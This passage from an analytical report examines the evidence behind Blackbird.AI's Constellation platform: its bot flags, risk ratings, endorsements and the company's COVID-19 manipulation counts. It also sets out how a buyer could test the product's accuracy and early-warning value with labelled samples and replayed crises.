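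The claim may partly describe work done by human analysts. Blackbird.AI sells a service called RAV3N Watch, in which analysts write threat assessments that include actor attribution. They can weigh evidence that doesn't fit in an API field, but they still lack the best evidence. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, Renée DiResta recalls that platforms could see IP addresses, login patterns and device information that outside researchers could not. Twitter might use those signals to conclude confidently that a network was operating from China, but could not always establish who ran it or whether the Chinese government directed it. In *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, Pamment and Smith (2022) likewise say that finding out who is behind an operation, and why, is a significant challenge because such operations are covert and designed to be deniable.

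If a Constellation report attributes activity to a state, the client should ask which analyst reached that conclusion and on what evidence. A state-affiliated cohort label and an estimated location in that country would not be enough evidence.

### The risk ratings

Blackbird.AI has several ratings for narratives, and the relationship between them is unclear.

| Rating | What the user gets | Inputs the company names |
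| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrative Risk Score | A ranking measure, announced in January 2024 | "Hundreds of risk signals", which clients can tailor |
| Weighted risk score | A number in the API | None |
| Risk badge | High, Medium or Low | None |
| Compass label | A label such as "Caution" | The claim and its wider context |
| Trend forecast (experimental) | A "Likely To Trend" badge and an explanation | Post count, engagement, platform reach and toxicity, among others |

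The first three may be one score under different names, but the documentation doesn't confirm this. Blackbird.AI launched the Narrative Risk Score together with the RAV3N Risk LLM, its own language model, which it says automates reports. The company also doesn't disclose how much the model contributes to the score.

Blackbird.AI does not publish the scale of its weighted risk score or the cut-offs between Low, Medium and High. An example query in the API reference filters for narratives scoring 54 or more, which suggests a range of 0 to 100, but the number may be arbitrary.

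The missing weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose the score combined only toxicity and bot activity, each out of 100. An angry customer complaint scores 90 for toxicity and 20 for bot activity, while a politely worded rumour scores 30 and 70. With equal weights, the complaint ranks first, by 55 to 50. If bot activity counts for 70% of the score, the rumour ranks first, by 58 to 41. Clients can tailor the real score, so a 60 may mean different things at different companies. A client that changes its settings also can't compare its scores from before and after the change.

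No published figures show how often narratives at each risk level go on to cause harm, so it is unclear whether the ratings are calibrated. A "High" narrative might damage the client half the time or one time in a hundred. The marketing for *RAV3N Agent* describes the assistant as "calibrated across over 50 client engagements", but that seems to refer to how it carries out an analyst's work, not to a comparison of risk scores with later events.

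Khaled told Mitra in 2021 that he avoided detail about countermeasures because it would make Blackbird.AI's methods easier to reverse-engineer. That is a fair reason for secrecy, and it could also apply to the weights. But it is a poor reason to withhold error rates or calibration figures, which would be of little use to an attacker.

In the same interview, Khaled criticised other firms for using engagement as a proxy for harm, since attackers can easily manipulate it. His criticism is sound, but it also applies to his own company's trend forecast, which uses engagement as one of its signals. The forecast predicts only whether posts will accelerate significantly in the near term. Blackbird.AI doesn't define "significantly" or "near term", so clients would have to define them to check whether a forecast came true.

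### What "Caution" means

The most detailed public example of a rating is a sample record in the *Constellation* reference, about Australia's expulsion of Iran's ambassador. The narrative has 398 posts, 7,713 engagements and a Compass label of "Caution". Its title describes the expulsion as a delayed but necessary response to long-known threats from the Iranian regime.

The explanation that comes with the label treats it as fact that the expulsion rested on "credible security concerns". The reason it gives for the caution is that "the claim's language includes subjective interpretation", which presumably refers to opinion words such as "delayed" and "necessary". The explanation doesn't call anything in the narrative false or suggest that bots spread it. It also doesn't mention a client, so the label can't be a judgement that the narrative endangers one. By this standard, nearly any opinion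 about a real event could receive a "Caution" label.

*Narrative Details* defines the "Caution" label more broadly, to mean that the narrative "touches on a sensitive or contested topic". *Narrative List* has a third version, a Compass Risk rating of Low, Medium or High, and recommends sorting by it to find geopolitical or influence-operation risk. That scale doesn't include "Caution", and the documentation doesn't explain how to convert between the two.

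The sample has no value for the weighted risk score, so it can't show whether a narrative labelled "Caution" also ranks as risky. A communications team that receives such a record should read the explanation before passing on the label, because an executive who sees only "Iran" and "Caution" could easily assume that the company faces a foreign influence campaign when the software has only detected people expressing an opinion.

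## What outsiders have found and how a buyer could test it

Analysts, award juries, NATO and a few users have judged Blackbird.AI favourably. None appears to have published a measurement of how often Constellation's flags are right, though a dedicated search of academic papers and procurement records might find one. A buyer who needs an error rate will probably have to measure it, and a basic test takes two people about a day each.

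### Analyst ratings and awards

The most prominent endorsements come from Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm. In June 2026 it placed Blackbird.AI among the "Market Shapers" in a chart of narrative intelligence startups. The company's announcement, *Blackbird.AI Is Positioned As A Market Shaper by Gartner* (2026), reports that Gartner ranked Blackbird.AI first on both of the chart's axes, potential to execute and potential to disrupt the market. In the passages it quotes, Gartner ties execution to scale, funding, customers and partnerships, and disruption to the replacement of older keyword tools. Gartner also contrasts the Market Shapers as a group with older tools that bot farms easily fool, but the quoted passages mention no test of any of these products. Cyabra, a competitor, advertises a Market Shaper placement in the same report on its page *How Fake Profiles Amplified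 Cracker Barrel's $100M Logo Crisis*.

The placement is better evidence about Blackbird.AI's business than about its technology, although UzZaman said it "validates our work and technology". Evidence about the business is still useful to a client signing a long contract, since small suppliers can fail.

Gartner called Blackbird.AI the "Company to Beat" in December 2025 and again in April 2026. *Gartner Names Blackbird.AI "Company to Beat" for Narrative Intelligence* lists the reasons as brand, thought leadership, new features and partnerships. Two of the five analysts behind the June chart wrote that report, so the two endorsements are not independent. Gartner's disclaimer describes its publications as opinions, not statements of fact. Blackbird.AI offers free copies of the June report, so a buyer can check the full text for any test of accuracy.

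The other awards are less informative. The company's *News* page lists a SINET16 Innovator Award from 2024 and places on Fast Company's lists of innovative companies and technologies, all of which reward innovation. The page also has the headline "Blackbird.AI Named a Notable Provider in External Threat Intelligence", which doesn't name the judge. It may be the research firm Forrester, but being on a list of providers would not be a test result. "Best Threat Detection Product of the Year" went to Compass Vision, the deepfake detector, so it has no bearing on bot flags or risk ratings. The company also reports, in *TAG Infosphere*, that the research firm of that name gave it 8.7 out of 10 in 2025, the highest score in its category. A buyer could ask TAG whether accuracy counted towards the score and, if so, how TAG measured it.

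### Customers and user reviews

The customers Blackbird.AI quotes or names are not neutral judges. Blackbird.AI quotes the US Army without naming the unit or describing any test. Weber Shandwick is a partner that uses Blackbird.AI's data in its own AI platform, HALO, and Khaled's company biography lists him as a member of the Weber Shandwick Collective.

NATO is a more impressive customer. In February 2026 its communications agency selected a consortium of Blackbird.AI and Brandwatch, a social listening company, to build a system for monitoring the information environment, according to TechIntelPro's *Brandwatch and Blackbird.AI Consortium Selected by NATO* (2026). A NATO official said the system "significantly enhances" the alliance's ability to deliver insights. The article is a press release and includes no evaluation results. Three other firms also contribute technology, so a good result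 for the whole system would not show how well Constellation works alone. NATO may have tested the products before choosing. If so, another government buyer could ask to see the results.

The US Air Force awarded Blackbird.AI an earlier contract in May 2020, under a programme for small businesses. It was a Phase 1 award, which usually pays a company to study whether an idea is feasible.

Independent user reviews are scarce. *Blackbird.AI Reviews* on G2, a site where users rate business software, has five, averaging 4.4 out of 5. Signal AI, which G2 lists as an alternative, has 188. Three of Blackbird.AI's reviews date from two weeks in October 2024 and the other two from consecutive days in May 2025. Reviews often cluster like this when a vendor requests them, and vendors tend to ask satisfied customers.

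The lowest rating, 3 out of 5, came on 22 May 2025 from an anonymous marketing user at a large company. This reviewer liked the dashboard and short summaries, and said the product helped the team understand risks early, but complained about limited data integration and visualisation, a complex setup and too few connections to other software. A head of media strategy, who gave 4.5, found Constellation especially useful in crises, but warned that it has a steep learning curve, isn't cheap and doesn't suit the average executive. A third reviewer gave full marks but wanted more information about cohorts and authors.

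Gartner's *Constellation Narrative Intelligence Platform*, a page of user reviews separate from its analysts' work, shows an average of 4.3 from three ratings. Another rating of one star would lower the average to 3.5. The most recent review praises the support team.

These reviews are fair evidence that some clients find the product useful and the staff helpful. They do little to establish the product's accuracy, because users cannot easily tell when a convincing chart of bot activity is wrong. None of the five G2 reviewers describes checking a flagged account.

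### The 2020 COVID-19 counts

Blackbird.AI's clearest public claims about the scale of manipulation are its counts of tweets about COVID-19. The largest count comes from the third volume of its COVID-19 report, which doesn't turn up in web searches. The figure is still available in Hoffmann's blog post *AI Platform Finds Fighting Disinformation Can Reunite Societies & Even Save Lives*, written for Nex Cubed, which had Blackbird.AI in its portfolio. Two versions of a smaller count appeared earlier, one in the company's press release, *Blackbird.AI Releases New Report on Disinformation Around COVID-19* (2020), and one in VentureBeat nine days later.

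| Source | Tweets studied | Tweets counted | Share | Description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Blackbird.AI Releases New Report on Disinformation Around COVID-19* | 40 million | 18 million | 45% | "manipulated to push harmful narratives" |
| VentureBeat | 49.8 million | 18.9 million | 38% | "inorganic" |
| Hoffmann | 119 million | 32 million | 27% | "manipulated content" |

The first two rows probably describe the same count. The release first gives the total as "over 40 million" and then drops the "over", which would be enough to turn 38% into 45%.

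The descriptions also differ. VentureBeat explained "inorganic" as manipulated in a way "not consistent with human behavior", which is about how a tweet spreads, while the press release's wording is about a tweet's purpose. A bot reposting official health advice could be inorganic without pushing a harmful narrative, and a person typing lies by hand could push one without being inorganic.

Hoffmann doesn't define "manipulated". The 32 million tweets belonged to three narratives: calls to reopen America, militias and the "Boogaloo" movement, and conspiracy theories about COVID-19. It is unclear whether the 119 million covered the whole COVID-19 conversation or just those three subjects. If they covered the whole conversation, the 27% leaves out manipulated tweets on every other subject. The fall from 38% to 27% is therefore not evidence that manipulation declined.

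A more serious problem is that Blackbird.AI counted a smaller share of tweets as inorganic in "Dem Panic", the alleged campaign against Democrats, than in the COVID-19 conversation as a whole. The share was 33.1% (839,764 of 2,535,059 tweets) for "Dem Panic" and 38% for the whole conversation. The company may have had other evidence of coordination, but its manipulation index didn't distinguish the supposed campaign from ordinary talk about the virus. Khaled also gave Government Technology a much smaller number, "something like 84,000 manipulated tweets", for what seems to be the same campaign. One of the figures may have a misplaced digit.

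Nobody appears to have directly reproduced or disputed these counts. The nearest comparison comes from Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers found that about half of more than 200 million COVID-19 tweets seemed to come from bots, according to Gizmodo's *Twitter Bots Drove the Push to 'Reopen America,' Study Finds* (2020). Beskow and Carley (2020), also at Carnegie Mellon, studied 206 million tweets from 27 million users and described elaborate information operations that used bots. Their data start on 15 March, three days after the period in VentureBeat's report ends.

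Carnegie Mellon's higher figure doesn't show that Blackbird.AI's was cautious. The researchers there were counting bots, while "inorganic" could also cover people, and both detectors could have counted too many. InsideHook reported that Twitter's policy team posted a link on 22 May 2020 to an explanation of how the term "bots" is "often misused". Twitter had account data that outside researchers lacked, but it also had a commercial reason to play bots down.

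The closest thing to a joint test came in October 2020. NewsGuard, which rates the credibility of news sites, supplied descriptions, examples and search terms for the false claims that the flu vaccine raises the risk of COVID-19 and that masks cause a dangerous build-up of carbon dioxide. Blackbird.AI's software then searched for matching content. NewsGuard's *The Social Media Platforms Say They Can’t Keep Up* (2020) reports that the software found a wide range of posts, videos and articles, including a tweet from an account with more than 97,000 followers that Twitter had neither removed nor labelled.

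This shows that the software could find real examples of a known rumour. The announcement doesn't give the share of matches that were wrong or the number of examples the software missed, and both companies had a product to promote. Finding a known claim is also easier than discovering one that nobody has described yet, which is what Blackbird.AI now promises Constellation will do.

### Figures in the press

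News outlets often quote Khaled as an expert, and some of his claims are easier to check than others. He told Fortune in February 2024 that explicit AI-generated images of Taylor Swift had been on the dark web for many weeks before they went viral. Another researcher could confirm that by finding dated copies. He also said foreign influence was "very likely" behind a story that the US government was hiding evidence of aliens, after a supposed alien body turned up in Mexico. He named no country and gave no figures. Americans have suspected a UFO cover-up for decades, so a burst of such posts could occur without foreign influence.

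Competitors gave different figures for fake activity in the backlash against the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel, which suggests treating any single vendor's number with caution. The backlash followed a logo change in August 2025. PeakMetrics flagged 44.5% of a sample of 52,000 X posts from the first 24 hours as likely bot activity, Gizmodo reported. Cyabra classed 21% of the profiles discussing the change as fake. Consultants hired by Cracker Barrel attributed 32% to 37% of the online criticism to fake accounts, according to a Wall Street Journal story quoted by investingLive (2025).

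These figures don't strictly contradict each other, because one is a share of posts, one a share of profiles and one a share of critical activity. But any of them could be used to support a headline such as "bots drove the outrage". PeakMetrics also flagged 49% of roughly 1,000 posts calling for a boycott, and concluded that the boycott was unlikely to be organic. The 49% is only 4.5 points above the share for all mentions, so it is weak evidence that bots pushed the boycott in particular. Cyabra links the fake profiles to a 10.5% fall in the share price, but investors could have been reacting to real customers.

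### The interest in finding an attack

Companies that sell protection from narrative attacks have an incentive to find them. Their clients may too, since a board would usually rather hear that bots caused a backlash than that customers dislike a decision. If a company wrongly attributes a backlash mostly to bots, the client could ignore real complaints.

Graphika's *(Don't) Blame it on the Bots* (2025) makes the strongest case against blaming bots for brand backlashes, though it doesn't name Blackbird.AI. In Graphika's experience, these backlashes often start with influential people in an online community, and bots join in later. Graphika cites research which found that the vast majority of people in vaccine-focused communities never engaged with bot posts criticising vaccines. It also points out that Korean pop fans post so much that they can look automated. Graphika competes with Blackbird.AI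 and sells the community analysis it recommends, so it isn't neutral either. Still, its argument could well fit the Bud Light boycott.

Blackbird.AI accepts part of this criticism. In *The Bot Myth*, a post on the company's blog, Duffield writes that bots are only one part of a complex landscape and that skilled human manipulators are also a significant threat. This answers the charge of counting only bots but doesn't address the possibility that no one is manipulating anything.

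The company's other answer is that it provides evidence. Khaled told Fortune that a client like Taylor Swift would get "the receipts" on how a story got out of control, so that she could potentially sue. Links to posts and a timeline would help a lawyer much more than a bot flag would, because US federal judges consider a method's known error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence.

Political bias is harder to judge from public figures. VentureBeat published manipulation scores for #QAnon (63%), #MAGA (57%) and #Pelosi (53%), all within the alleged campaign against Democrats. That list could reflect bias, or Trump supporters' hashtags may really have attracted more manipulation. A buyer would need scores for equally heated hashtags on the left, and a manual check of the accounts on both sides, to tell which.

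### How to measure the bot-like flag

A buyer can estimate the flag's error rates by having people label a random sample of accounts without seeing the flags. The buyer should first ask Blackbird.AI what it means by "bot-like" and write down the definition. Otherwise the company could reasonably object that the labellers were looking for something else.

As an invented example, suppose a project on X contains 10,000 accounts and Constellation flags 900 of them. A colleague draws 200 flagged and 400 unflagged accounts at random, mixes them and removes the flags. Two people then independently label each account as bot, genuine or undecided, and discuss any disagreements. They find 120 bots among the 200 flagged accounts and 8 among the 400 unflagged ones.

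| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts in the project | 900 | 9,100 |
| Accounts labelled | 200 | 400 |
| Bots found | 120 | 8 |
| Share that are bots | 60% | 2% |
| 95% range for that share | 53% to 67% | 1% to 4% |
| Estimated bots in the project | 540 | 182 |

Precision is 60%. The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 7 percentage points either way. If the labellers were undecided about 20 of the other 80 flagged accounts, precision could be as high as 70% before allowing for sampling error.

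The estimate of missed bots is much rougher. Constellation would have caught 540 of about 722 bots, or 75%. But the unflagged sample contained only 8 bots and could easily have contained 4 or 15, so the true share could be anywhere from about 60% to 85%. A buyer who cares mostly about missed bots should label more unflagged accounts. Constellation may never have evaluated accounts with an empty flag, so it would also help to sample them separately from those marked "false".

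A salesperson could truthfully quote a false positive rate of 4% from the same results (about 360 of roughly 9,280 genuine accounts flagged), even though 40% of the flags are wrong.

At five minutes per account, labelling all 600 takes each person 50 hours. Labelling only 100 flagged accounts takes each person about eight hours and estimates precision to within about 10 percentage points. That is enough to tell a good classifier from a bad one, but it doesn't measure how many bots the classifier missed. The buyer should set a pass mark before starting, and it should be much higher for naming accounts publicly than for choosing which ones to read first.

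Human labels can be wrong too, especially if the labellers rely on the same clues as the software. Accounts whose owners are known are a useful check. According to Graphika, when researchers ran Botometer on such accounts, it classed about half the members of the US Congress and 18% of Reuters journalists as bots. A buyer with a project on a political subject could see how Constellation classes the politicians and journalists in it. If it flags none of 100 such accounts, its false positive rate for accounts like these is probably below 3%. Comparing the results for Republican and Democratic politicians would also give a first indication of political bias, though some politicians' staff use scheduling tools that make an account look automated.

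Accounts known to be fake are harder to find. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts) describes an experiment in which researchers bought fake engagement to see whether platforms would catch it. Because they had bought the engagement, they knew in advance that it was fake. A company shouldn't copy this, because it would probably break the platforms' rules, but it could ask researchers for a list of accounts from past experiments.

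### How to test the early warning

To test the risk ratings, a buyer can replay past crises and compare Constellation with a simple volume alert, such as one that goes off when a day's mentions exceed three times the daily average of the previous four weeks. The replay should also include quiet months and scares that came to nothing, because a tool that rates everything "High" would get a perfect score on crises alone.

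Few companies have had enough crises for this replay, so the buyer may need to include competitors' crises. Suppose the replay covers ten crises. Constellation gives a "High" rating before the first national news story in eight of them, typically nine hours ahead, and produces 60 false alarms. The volume alert goes off before the story in seven, typically six hours ahead, and produces 15 false alarms.

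The comparison that seems to favor Constellation isn't fair yet, because a more sensitive volume alert would also go off earlier. The buyer should lower the alert's threshold until it also produces 60 false alarms, then compare the warning times again. The client would be paying for any hours of warning that Constellation still adds. The difference between catching eight crises and catching seven means very little, because a tool that catches eight out of ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%.

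Hindsight can spoil a test that replays a past crisis. The test must use only search queries that the client would have used before the crisis, so a brewer testing the Bud Light case can't include the influencer's name. Platforms may have since removed some of the posts and accounts, including the fake ones. If a language model was trained after the crisis, its training data may also include the outcome and influence how it rates the early posts.

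A live trial avoids all three problems. For three months, the client records the time of every "High" rating and every volume alert. Someone who doesn't know which system raised each alarm then judges whether it deserved attention. If no real crisis occurs during the trial, it will measure only false alarms, and the replay will remain the only evidence on warning time.
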